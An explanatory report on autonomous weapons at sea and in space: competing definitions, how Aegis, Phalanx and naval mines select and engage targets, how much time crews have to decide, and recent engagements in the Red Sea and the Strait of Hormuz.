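# Autonomous weapons at sea and in space: whether machines may open fire without a human decision

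## What an autonomous weapon is and where a human can decide

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have carried such weapons for more than forty years, mostly as a last defence against incoming missiles. The United States is developing interceptors that may have to work the same way from orbit. The dispute is over whether a ship or satellite may open fire when no person has decided on that particular shot.

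Governments and campaigners disagree about whether machines may open fire without a human decision, and the Pentagon's own statements seem to conflict. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose what to hit. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots want a treaty that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two years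 to work out an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

### From the first echo to the shot

Take a warship whose radar picks up an aircraft that nobody aboard expected, 150 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres a second. The crew has ten minutes before it is overhead. Six steps lie between the first echo and the aftermath of a shot, and together they make up the engagement chain:

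1. Detect: the radar receives an echo that is neither weather nor waves.
2. Track: the combat system joins successive echoes into a track, its record of one object with a position, a speed and a presumed identity.
3. Identify: crew and software work out what the object is. Does it answer the electronic query that airliners and friendly aircraft answer? Is it on an air route? Does the pilot reply by radio?
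4. Authorise: the ship is cleared to shoot at this track.
5. Fire.
6. Assess: did the shot hit, and does the ship need another?

Software can do much of this without controversy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argued that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it does alone, and a radar that builds tracks by itself differs from a gun that picks its own target. The debate is mostly about step four, and about step three to the extent that whoever authorises the shot relies on it.

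A person can enter the chain in three ways. The first is human approval ("human in the loop"), where the chain stops at step four until a person approves the attack on that track. The second is human veto ("human on the loop"), where the chain continues through step four automatically, and a person who is watching can stop it before or during step five. If the officer on watch does nothing, whether because of doubt, distraction or a dead screen, the ship holds its fire under human approval but shoots under human veto.

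Before step one, perhaps a day earlier, the captain sets limits on what kinds of target the system may attack, where, for how long and under what conditions. The system then fires within those limits. The captain's decision covers a category of objects and was made before this aircraft took off.

Limits can be combined with approval or with a veto, and in practice a veto without any limits would be reckless. Whether limits alone amount to a human decision is contested. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Türkiye said it understood the text under discussion to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human authorised earlier, according to a United Nations transcript. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which draws on a 2020 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Stockholm International Peace Research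 Institute, is stricter. It treats restrictions on the type of target as one of several controls that a user has to combine, and holds that human input at an earlier phase cannot replace control during use.

### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how US forces develop and field these weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator. The category includes weapons that an operator can override, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". A weapon meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. These categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, points out. They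 may change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new text seems to have become public by early December.

The ICRC (2022), the humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon by what triggers its strike. A person switches the weapon on or launches it, and information from its sensors then triggers the strike on the basis of a generalised "target profile", which might be a heat signature, a radar emission or a combination of speed and heading. That person therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon hits.

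The third definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. The December draft of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in to do any of the three. The definition still applies when an operator has set the target's parameters or when people use the system only to damage objects.

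The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Hours before the adoption, he read out how the group understood the characterisation, in a statement recorded in the United Nations transcript. Whether a system fits the characterisation depends on what it "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose behind its design. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A government therefore cannot exclude a weapon from the category by calling it defensive.

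The American and Geneva texts also set nearly the same standard for how specific a human choice has to be. Under the directive, an operator may select a group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy aircraft, but a general class or model of aircraft does not count as a group. The Geneva chair treated a formation that the attack's planners have picked out as a human choice, but not a category within which the system finds its own targets. On the warship, an officer who approves fire at the four tracks now on the screen has selected them, while one who switches on automatic fire against anti-ship missiles in general has set a limit in advance.

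### An old gun that meets all three

A close-in weapon system is a short-range automatic gun or missile launcher that serves as a ship's last defence against incoming weapons. The US Navy's gun of this type, Phalanx, went to sea in 1980. Its radar searches the sky, and its computer uses each object's movement to calculate whether the object threatens the ship. In automatic mode, the gun fires at any object that meets its criteria. The 1980 system did this with fixed rules and no machine learning.

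Under the American definition, the gun is plainly an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, since a sailor can stop it but need not do anything for it to fire. It also fits the ICRC's definition, because "fast, inbound and on course to hit" is a target profile. The Geneva wording is a little harder to apply because it uses the word "identify", and the gun measures only how an object moves, without establishing what the object is. Some delegations had worried that the word would narrow the category, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair added the sentence on operator-set parameters to meet that concern. With that sentence, and with a test based on capability, it is hard to see how the definition would exclude the gun, although the December draft left open a later exclusion of certain types of system.

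Scharre and Horowitz argued that a definition covering wide swathes of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people who worry about autonomous weapons worry about future ones. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have human-supervised autonomous modes. They are probably right about the worry, but their argument is less helpful for drafting, because a definition has to draw a line somewhere and they found no clear boundary between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" machines. The ICRC (2016) reported that many experts likewise saw no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons.

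Calling a gun an autonomous weapon does not imply that using it is wrong. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats the use of autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships as an existing practice, generally in places without civilians and often under supervision. The ICRC is alarmed that those constraints are loosening.

The Pentagon official quoted by NDTV said that the department's "AI technologies" do not autonomously select or strike targets. That can be true and still leave out the rule-based gun that has been on American warships for decades. In automatic mode, the gun selects and strikes targets, but it contains no AI in the sense the official presumably meant.

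A weapon capable of autonomy does not necessarily fire every shot autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. A ship's gun has a switch that sets whether a sailor must approve each shot or only watches. On the Geneva reading, the gun is an autonomous weapon in either setting, but the sailor makes the decision to fire only when approval is required.

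### What is different at sea and in orbit

Suppose the unknown aircraft releases a missile, which drops to five metres above the waves. A radar mounted 20 metres up cannot detect it until it clears the horizon, roughly 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile then takes about 90 seconds to reach the ship, while a supersonic one at 850 metres a second takes 33. Detecting, tracking and identifying it use up part of that time, as does the flight of the ship's interceptor. The crew had ten minutes to consider the aircraft, but a person may have only a few seconds to decide whether to fire at the missile, or no useful time if several arrive together.

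Distances are greater in orbit than at sea, but there is hardly more time to decide. A ballistic missile's boost phase, the first part of its flight while its engines burn, lasts about three to five minutes, and an interceptor meant to hit the missile during that phase must be fired well before it ends. A satellite in low orbit moves at more than seven kilometres a second and stays in view of any one ground station for about ten minutes at best. An order to fire or to stop may therefore have to pass through relay satellites, and an enemy has good reason to jam the link.

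Communications matter even more on an uncrewed vessel or a satellite, because the operator must veto an attack by radio, whereas a sailor on a crewed ship can do so from a few metres away. If the radio message does not arrive, whether the weapon fires depends on the default its designers chose. The reason for firing is also weaker, since an automatic gun on an empty vessel protects equipment and whatever the vessel was guarding, but no lives aboard. US policy nonetheless exempts weapons on both crewed and uncrewed platforms from the same special senior review, provided that an operator supervises the weapon and the targets are objects, not people.

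People usually argue that sea and space suit autonomous weapons because few civilians are there. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. Missiles and warships are always military objects, while a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again when the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This is persuasive for a missile in mid-ocean, but much less so in a strait full of tankers with airliners overhead, where the system could mistake a civilian object for a military one. Many satellites are also more like the bus than the warship, because one spacecraft can relay an army's orders and a hospital's telephone calls in the same minute, and whether it is a military target depends on how people are using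 it.

### Three acts that the debate merges

When an aircraft fires a missile at a ship, the ship can shoot down the missile (interception) or the aircraft (counterattack), or the ship's government can strike the state that sent the aircraft (retaliation). People use "automatic response" for all three, and the definitions do not distinguish between them because each refers only to a "target".

If the system has classified its target correctly, an interceptor destroys an object with nobody aboard. The evidence for shooting is that the object is flying towards the ship. The argument for leaving this decision to a machine is that a person would be too slow, and it is strong but limited.

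Most of that case no longer holds when the target is the aircraft rather than the missile. The aircraft has a crew, and somebody has to establish that it, and not another nearby, launched the missile. Destroying it will not usually stop a missile that guides itself, so the captain no longer has to decide within the 90 seconds, but cannot wait indefinitely because the aircraft may have a second missile. Retaliation requires somebody to establish also whether the government ordered the attack, a pilot acted alone, or it was an accident. It stops nothing already in the air, so the argument from reaction time does not apply to it. The remaining arguments are about deterrence, which means making an enemy believe that a reply is certain, and they need a separate defence.

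Existing proposals differ in how well they separate the three acts. The U.S. Department of Defense does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend ships and bases by engaging objects "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". This exemption depends on the purpose of the shot, and on a natural reading it covers only interception. The ICRC's proposed restriction depends on the nature of the target. A warship is as military by nature as a missile, so that restriction alone would let a machine fire on the ship that launched the attack, with hundreds of sailors aboard.

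## How a warship's defences fire automatically

A warship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it clears the horizon, and the distance at which that happens depends on two heights:

d ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The heights are in metres, and d is the distance in kilometres at which the missile comes into view. The formula starts from the distance to the horizon, which from a height h on a sphere of radius R is about √(2Rh), or 3.57√h for the Earth. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers treat the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, which raises 3.57 to 4.12.

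With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, as in the earlier example, d is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 kilometres. That leaves the ship 90 seconds against a missile flying at Mach 0.9 (about 306 metres a second) and 32.5 seconds against one flying at Mach 2.5 (850 metres a second).

A taller mast brings only a limited gain, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. Doubling that height to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres, which gives the ship 25 more seconds of warning against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one. The ship gains more time if an aircraft or another ship detects the missile first and passes the data on.

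### How much of that time is left for a decision

Suppose the ship needs five seconds to turn the first echoes into a reliable track, its interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and the captain wants to destroy the missile at least five kilometres away. These are round figures, chosen to illustrate how the available time is used.

| Seconds after the missile comes into view | Mach 0.9 | Mach 2.5 |
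|---|---|---|
| Missile hits the ship | 90 | 32.5 |
| Missile is 5 km away | 74 | 27 |
| Last moment to launch an interceptor | 68 | 21 |
| **Seconds left to identify, decide and launch, after tracking** | **63** | **16** |
| The same, shared among four missiles taken one at a time | 16 each | 4 each |

An officer has about a minute to respond to a single subsonic missile, which is enough time to approve the shot. A supersonic missile leaves only 16 seconds, and the launch itself takes up some of that time. If four supersonic missiles arrive together, the officer cannot realistically approve each shot separately, and approving all four at once would mean checking four tracks in the time available for one.

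The captain would also like time for a second shot in case the first misses. If it takes three seconds to see the result, the ship must fire the first interceptor within 57 seconds of a subsonic missile's appearance, which is manageable. For the supersonic missile the limit is about four seconds, and the ship doesn't yet have a reliable track by then. Even a fully automatic system gets only one try, so a crew that wants two interceptors in the air has to fire them together.

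A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second, by contrast, takes more than nine minutes to cover the same 27.6 kilometres, which gives a person plenty of time to approve a shot at it. The argument that people react too slowly applies only if dozens of drones arrive together or missiles come with them.

### Aegis, from radar to launch

Aegis is the combat system that connects the radar, computers and missiles of American cruisers and destroyers. It first went to sea in 1983, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) reports that 84 American ships carry it.

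The radar can search the sky, track more than 100 targets and help guide missiles at the same time. A computer called Command and Decision then merges the reports of several sensors into a single track file (Watermolen, 2025, *The shield of the fleet*). The crew and software assign each track an identity based on clues such as its speed, height, route and answer to the friend-or-foe query. The computer also compares the track with the doctrine statements active at that moment. The Navy training text *Fire Control Systems* describes these if-then rules as defining "automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions".

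In Watermolen's account, operators then select the weapon, and the weapon control system calculates the timing and the point of interception. Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis developer Lockheed Martin, described more automation in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis*. He said the software itself pairs missiles with targets and assesses whether to use a long-range interceptor early or wait. It can also use data from sensors that are not on the ship, which eases the horizon problem.

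Older interceptors need a separate radar on the ship to illuminate the target during the last part of their flight. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has three of these illuminators and a Ticonderoga-class cruiser has four. A salvo can therefore overload the equipment as well as the crew, which is one reason the Navy has been moving to missiles that depend less on illuminators.

An invented doctrine statement might read:

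> IF the track is flying below 30 metres
> AND it is faster than 200 metres a second
> AND it is closing on this ship and is within 25 kilometres
> AND nobody has identified it as friendly or civilian
> THEN assign two interceptors and fire without waiting for approval.

If the last line were "prepare to fire and wait for an order", a person would decide whether to fire under the same conditions. Under the rule as written, an airliner's main protection is the first line, because airliners do not cruise at 30 metres. A friendly fighter flying low with a broken transponder could meet every condition. If the captain raised the height limit to 12,000 metres to catch missiles that dive from above, an airliner's safety would depend entirely on the last condition, and so on somebody having identified it correctly.

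### From manual to Auto-Special

The fullest public account of the modes is in Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), for which Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia. It lists four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the track | Target the track and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Make the final decision to fire |
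| Auto SM | Does more of the work | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Targets and fires at any track that meets the active rule | Nothing, though a person can stop it |

The first three settings require a human to approve firing, while Auto-Special lets the ship fire unless a human vetoes it. Each doctrine statement has its own setting, so a captain might use Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

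*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) gives a different list, with no manual mode: Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The two lists may reflect different versions of the software or different names for the same functions. Scharre's list seems more reliable, because Scharre watched a crew use the settings in a simulator with the centre's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, while Singer gives no source.

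Scharre also timed the mock engagements. In manual mode, the team launched well under a minute after the track appeared, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds. Given the time available, as set out above, a manual shot would be in time for the subsonic missile but probably too late for the supersonic one, and Semi-Auto would be borderline. These were practised sailors facing one simulated track that they knew was coming, so a crew in combat might well be slower.

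It is less clear how often captains go as far as Auto-Special. Galluch told Scharre that a captain never sails with weapons doctrine active unless expecting a fight. Galluch was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with none switched on, provided it was tested and ready. But Calabrese told The War Zone that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and that crews would have to rely on automation more and more. Lockheed sells that automation, and Calabrese was talking partly about routine tasks such as dividing up radar time. Galluch is the better witness to how captains behave, but spoke before the missile and drone attacks of recent years.

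### Who writes the rules and who can stop them

Work on the doctrine starts months before a ship sails. A review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the planned missions and the intelligence on the region. It then recommends a set of statements to the captain, who approves them. Some statements are for ordinary conditions, when the crew has time to examine each threat, and others are for saturation, when more threats arrive than the crew can handle. Galluch grouped the saturation statements so that one button would activate all of them, after tests of how they overlapped.

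When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to check whether any local traffic would trigger them. Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. Granting authority to use force in advance is called predelegation, and Scharre describes Auto-Special as predelegation to a computer.

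A crew can stop the system in several ways. The most direct is the Fire Inhibit Switch, which takes a key. When the key is removed or turned to red, no current can reach the weapons, even if the software sends a command to fire. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. The crew can also break off an engagement before launch or destroy an interceptor in flight, as Galluch's team did with a simulated one a few seconds after launch.

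During the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch gave the order, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. Used this way, the mode is closer to approval than to a veto, because nothing fires until a person who can see the track turns the key. However, the key does not select a track, so while it is green the computer may fire at anything that meets the rule. In a saturation attack the officer would presumably leave it green, and the crew would then have only a veto. They would have a little longer to use it because a button can destroy an interceptor in flight, but at 900 metres a second an interceptor reaches a target five kilometres away in less than six seconds.

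### Phalanx, the gun that measures only movement

If a missile gets past the interceptors, the ship's last defence is often Phalanx, whose gun, radars and computer share one swivelling mount. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) describes it as a standalone system built to react faster than a person can. Because Phalanx does not rely on Aegis, it can in principle keep working when Aegis fails, although the Navy has since connected the two to let them coordinate.

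The computer checks whether each object found by the search radar is coming closer, is moving at a speed within the set limits, and is on a course that could hit the ship. If an object meets all three conditions, a second radar tracks it more precisely and the gun turns towards it. In automatic mode, the gun fires once the object is in range. The radar then follows both the shells and the target, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it. Without this correction, a small error in aim or a gust of wind would send the whole burst wide.

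An engagement lasts only seconds, according to figures in National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*. The gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, and is effective out to about 1,490 metres. A missile at Mach 0.9 crosses that distance in just under five seconds, during which the gun can fire about 365 rounds. The magazine holds 1,550, enough for about four such engagements before someone has to reload it. A missile at Mach 2.5 is in range for less than two seconds, and the gun can fire only about 130 rounds. If a second missile follows closely, the gun may still be engaging the first when it arrives.

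Phalanx has no friend-or-foe check of its own. It selects targets by their movement and does not determine who launched an object, whether a pilot is inside, or what lies behind it, although the shells can travel 5.5 kilometres. The crew has to judge these things, mainly when choosing whether to leave the gun in automatic mode. A sailor who spots a mistake after the gun starts firing has at most a few seconds to stop the burst and cannot recall the shells already fired.

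The newer Block 1B version adds an infrared sensor and can also engage hovering helicopters, drones and small boats. This is useful against the threats ships now face, but it makes a target's speed and path a weaker safeguard against firing on something harmless. Few things other than a missile fly very fast and low straight at a warship, while many harmless boats and helicopters move slowly near one, often with people aboard.

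### What ships have shot down since 2023

American destroyers have used these defences in combat since 19 October 2023, when they began intercepting missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. In December 2023 USS Mason shot down an attack drone that was heading towards it, although officials were not sure that the ship was the target (Correll, 2023, *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*). The ship fired because of the drone's heading, which radar can measure.

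The closest publicly known call came on 30 January 2024, when USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile about a mile away. US destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and officials called this the first use of the gun in the campaign, according to *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN report syndicated in Style Magazine. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds and eight miles in about 42 seconds.

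Why the missile got so close remains unexplained. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024), a senior defence official confirmed the distance but declined to say why the crew had used the gun rather than one of the ship's several longer-range weapons. The official rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated.

The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 brought heavier attacks. On 4 May, Iran launched missiles and drones at USS Truxtun and USS Mason as they entered the Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, and sent small boats against them. Neither ship was hit, and other air defence forces helped to shoot down the threats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iran Attacked Two US Navy Destroyers During First Day of "Project Freedom"* (2026). Three days later the same two ships and USS Rafael Peralta came under fire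 on the way out. No American ship was struck, according to a statement by CENTCOM (2026), the command in charge of US forces in the Middle East. The statement reports in a single sentence that US forces intercepted the attack and struck the launch sites and command posts behind it, but it does not suggest that the strikes ashore were automatic.

USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles over a whole deployment, according to *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026). These tallies come mostly from one side in a war. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit two US destroyers, but CENTCOM denied it, according to *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (Naval Today, 2026).

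No public account of these engagements gives the mode in which the weapons fired. The Navy refused to give Military.com details about Gravely, or about nearly every other engagement in the area, according to *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024). Gravely's gun may well have fired by itself, with about five seconds to go. But a subsonic missile could have been on the ship's radar for more than a minute by then, so an officer might have cleared the gun to fire at that track well before it came into range. If the drones Spruance faced came one or two at a time, there would have been time for someone to approve every shot.

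This gap weakens an argument for autonomous weapons. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, lists Phalanx among the automated systems in long use and argues that some of these systems have proved autonomous weapons effective and accurate. He may be right about the machines. The engagements since 2023 are good evidence that the missiles, guns and crews work together, but they cannot show how well the automatic modes choose targets unless the Navy discloses when it used those modes.

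### Whether the captain has already decided

Galluch thinks people decide on every shot Aegis fires, even in Auto-Special. The aim is always that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". The captain approved the rules, had them tested against local traffic and switched them on for a reason, and the computer then carries out that decision. Scharre finds this persuasive, and contrasts Aegis with the US Army's Patriot air defence system as it was in 2003. Patriot's operators chose from a few modes whose rules the designers had written years earlier. An Aegis captain shapes the rules for a particular deployment and usually has long experience. Galluch, for example, had served for 18 years before taking command of a destroyer.

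CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, rates a ship's defence against missiles and torpedoes as one of the lower-risk uses of autonomy in *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the idea that this makes Aegis a precedent for robots that hunt on their own. He says a real equivalent would be to set the ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off.

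The objection is that the captain chose a set of conditions, and some object met them later. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, favours these weapons but describes the same sequence, in which a person activates the weapon and the weapon then selects the target. On this description, a captain who activates Auto-Special has decided that fast, low, inbound objects should be shot down, but knows nothing about the one that will appear ten minutes later. Work acknowledges in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that this sequence makes mistaken attacks on friendly forces or civilians more likely.

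Singer also doubts the modes that require approval. In Singer's reading of past accidents, being "in the loop" gave the crew only a veto that nobody was willing to use against the computer. If Singer is right, moving from Auto-Special to Semi-Auto adds less human judgement than the table of modes suggests.

Galluch and the objectors largely agree about what happens aboard the ship. How much the objection matters depends on how broad the conditions are and how long ago the captain activated them. Hardly anything except a missile fits "below 30 metres, very fast and closing", so a captain who knows only that a target meets those conditions knows nearly enough to decide whether to fire. Many more things fit "any unidentified aircraft within 40 kilometres", so the captain needs to know more. A captain who activates the rule on seeing a raid has also judged the current situation, including which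 friendly aircraft are up and where the air routes run. If the captain activated it at dawn, that judgement may be out of date by the time the ship fires. Galluch's habit of leaving doctrine off until it is needed answers a good part of the objection, but it is harder to keep up in a strait where missiles may arrive on any day of a long deployment.

Reserving Auto-Special for missiles and requiring a person to act before firing at aircraft would also limit automatic fire to interception. The captain makes that choice when approving the rules, because the computer represents both a missile and the aircraft that launched it as tracks. Calabrese told The War Zone that one trade-off in matching weapons to targets is whether to "shoot the archer", meaning to destroy the launching platform before it can fire.

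## Mines, missiles and uncrewed vessels that attack without a crew

Once armed, sea mines explode when their trigger detects a ship, and the people who laid them may be hundreds of kilometres away. Most have no equivalent of the key that a destroyer's crew can turn to stop the ship's weapons from firing. Scharre and Horowitz compare a mine with a toaster because both use a very simple switch and operate without a human in the loop once activated, although the risks are radically different. A mine fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because a sensor reading triggers the strike, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons explicitly excludes mines.

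### How a mine selects a ship

A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, an old American manual on Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, describes one design in which each horn on the mine's case holds a glass vial of acid. The hull breaks the vial, the acid activates a battery cell, and the current fires the detonator. An influence mine explodes when it detects a nearby ship by the magnetism of its steel hull, the noise of its engine and propeller, or the drop in water pressure it causes as it moves. Some influence mines must detect two of these at once.

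An acoustic trigger sets off a mine only if the noise reaches a set level after building up at a set rate. The noise of an explosion builds up too fast, so it does not set off the mine, which goes inactive for a short time. Designers also had to keep schools of porpoises from setting the mine off. But these checks only separate ships from other things in the sea. According to the manual, mines that work on their own cannot distinguish hostile vessels from friendly ones.

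Timers and counters add further conditions. The manual describes clocks that arm a mine up to 100 days after laying, and others that disable it after 3 to 210 days. A ship counter makes the mine ignore a set number of passing vessels, so that a lane looks safe after a minesweeper has gone through. A mine set to ignore five ships attacks the sixth, whether it is a destroyer or a ferry. Sutton (2026) reports in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* that Iranian influence mines can have both an arming delay and a counter.

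Navies have also built mines that leave the decision to detonate to a person. In a controlled minefield, a cable carries each mine's signal to a station on shore, where the staff can detonate the mine or just watch. They can also set the equipment to send the firing signal automatically, so the same minefield can work with or without human approval. With an independent mine, nobody can approve or veto the detonation. Whoever lays it decides only where it goes, what triggers it and how long it stays live.

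The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, in service from 1979 to 2001, was more selective. It was a torpedo in a casing anchored to the bottom in deep water, where it could wait for weeks or months. When the mine detected the sound signature of a hostile submarine, as distinct from those of surface ships and friendly submarines, it released the torpedo to search for the target. With a reach of 7,300 metres, one CAPTOR could cover about 167 square kilometres. At 28 knots, the torpedo would need more than eight minutes to travel that far. People were therefore left out for a different reason than with Phalanx, because there might have been time to consult an officer, but the mine had no practical way to contact one.

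### An early treaty on weapons that fire unattended

Russia and Japan laid mines extensively in their war of 1904–1905, and other governments wanted to protect neutral shipping. The result was *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its first article has three rules:

- A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
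- A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo must become harmless when it misses.

These rules require a weapon to become harmless once it is no longer where its user meant it to be. They do not require the weapon to recognise its target or a person to approve the shot. Designers can build in this safeguard and inspectors can test it, which is harder with a requirement for adequate human judgement.

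The convention covers only contact mines. It allows a moored mine to remain live for months while attached to its cable. Belligerents promise to do their utmost to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", but the convention does not define that time. They must announce the danger zones once they stop watching the mines, though only as soon as military needs permit. Article 2 forbids mining an enemy's coast and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a government that names any military purpose can claim to comply. Under Article 7, the treaty applies only if every belligerent is a party.

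The 1907 Hague treaty on automatic contact mines has never been strictly applicable in any war since, according to *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, an article on the treaty's history. The article nevertheless concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law, which binds even states that did not sign the treaty.

### Mines in the Strait of Hormuz

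Mines are still in use. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, stray mines drifted across the Black Sea as far as Turkish and Romanian waters, the danger the rule on broken moorings was meant to prevent. Mines have also been laid in the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's busiest oil routes, during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated in June that about 80 had been laid there, according to Schuler (2026), in *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*.

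US officials identified the mines reported there as the Maham-3 and Maham-7, according to Avaz's *Iranska klopka*, which credits CBS News. The Maham-3 floats on a cable below the depth of passing keels, detects a ship by sound and detonates 120 kilograms of explosive. The 1907 convention does not cover it because it is an influence mine, though it would cover Iran's older Maham-1, which has contact horns.

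The duties to give notice and to remove mines fit Hormuz better, at least as a standard for judging what Iran did. In April the Revolutionary Guards published a map of a "danger zone" that appeared to direct ships north towards the Iranian coast, as iDNES.cz's *Íránci neví, kam umístili miny v Hormuzském průlivu, tvrdí Američané* reported. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said Iran laid the mines to move ships to its side of the strait and hoped one day to charge them. If he is right, the notice that the convention requires for the safety of shipping also helped Iran threaten ships into taking that route.

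US officials said Iran could not find all its mines or remove all of those it did find, according to Gândul's *Motivul halucinant pentru care Iranul nu poate redeschide Strâmtoarea Ormuz*, citing the New York Times. The claim comes from Iran's enemy, but the problem is a familiar one with mines. A navy that has lost track of a mine cannot warn ships about it or remove it.

In August the American commander in the region said his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes, but a maritime information centre warned the same day of drifting or uncharted mines in and near them (Schuler, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). In November the Guards said that ships on an "unauthorized" route would "definitely" hit mines (Xinhua, *Iran's IRGC says 2 "violating" tankers hit mines in Hormuz Strait*, 2026). A mine cannot detect whether a tanker has permission,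 so mines can enforce such a rule only if they stay in the mined area and ships that follow the rule keep out of it.

Naval experts doubt the Guards' almost daily reports of mine strikes, according to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026). Maritime agencies usually attribute damage in the area to "unknown projectiles", according to *Iran says three tankers hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (Infokava). New mines are still a real danger. On 29 November a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat that the US military said was trying to lay mines, according to *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026).

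### Missiles that search for their ship

A mine waits for a target to come to it, whereas an anti-ship missile has to find one that may have moved since launch. Older missiles such as the American Harpoon used only radar to find their targets. Defense Media Network reports that more than once during the Cold War, a missile that missed its target or followed a decoy went on to hit another vessel. In December 1988, a Harpoon with a dummy warhead, fired in a US exercise near Hawaii, hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek and killed one of its crew.

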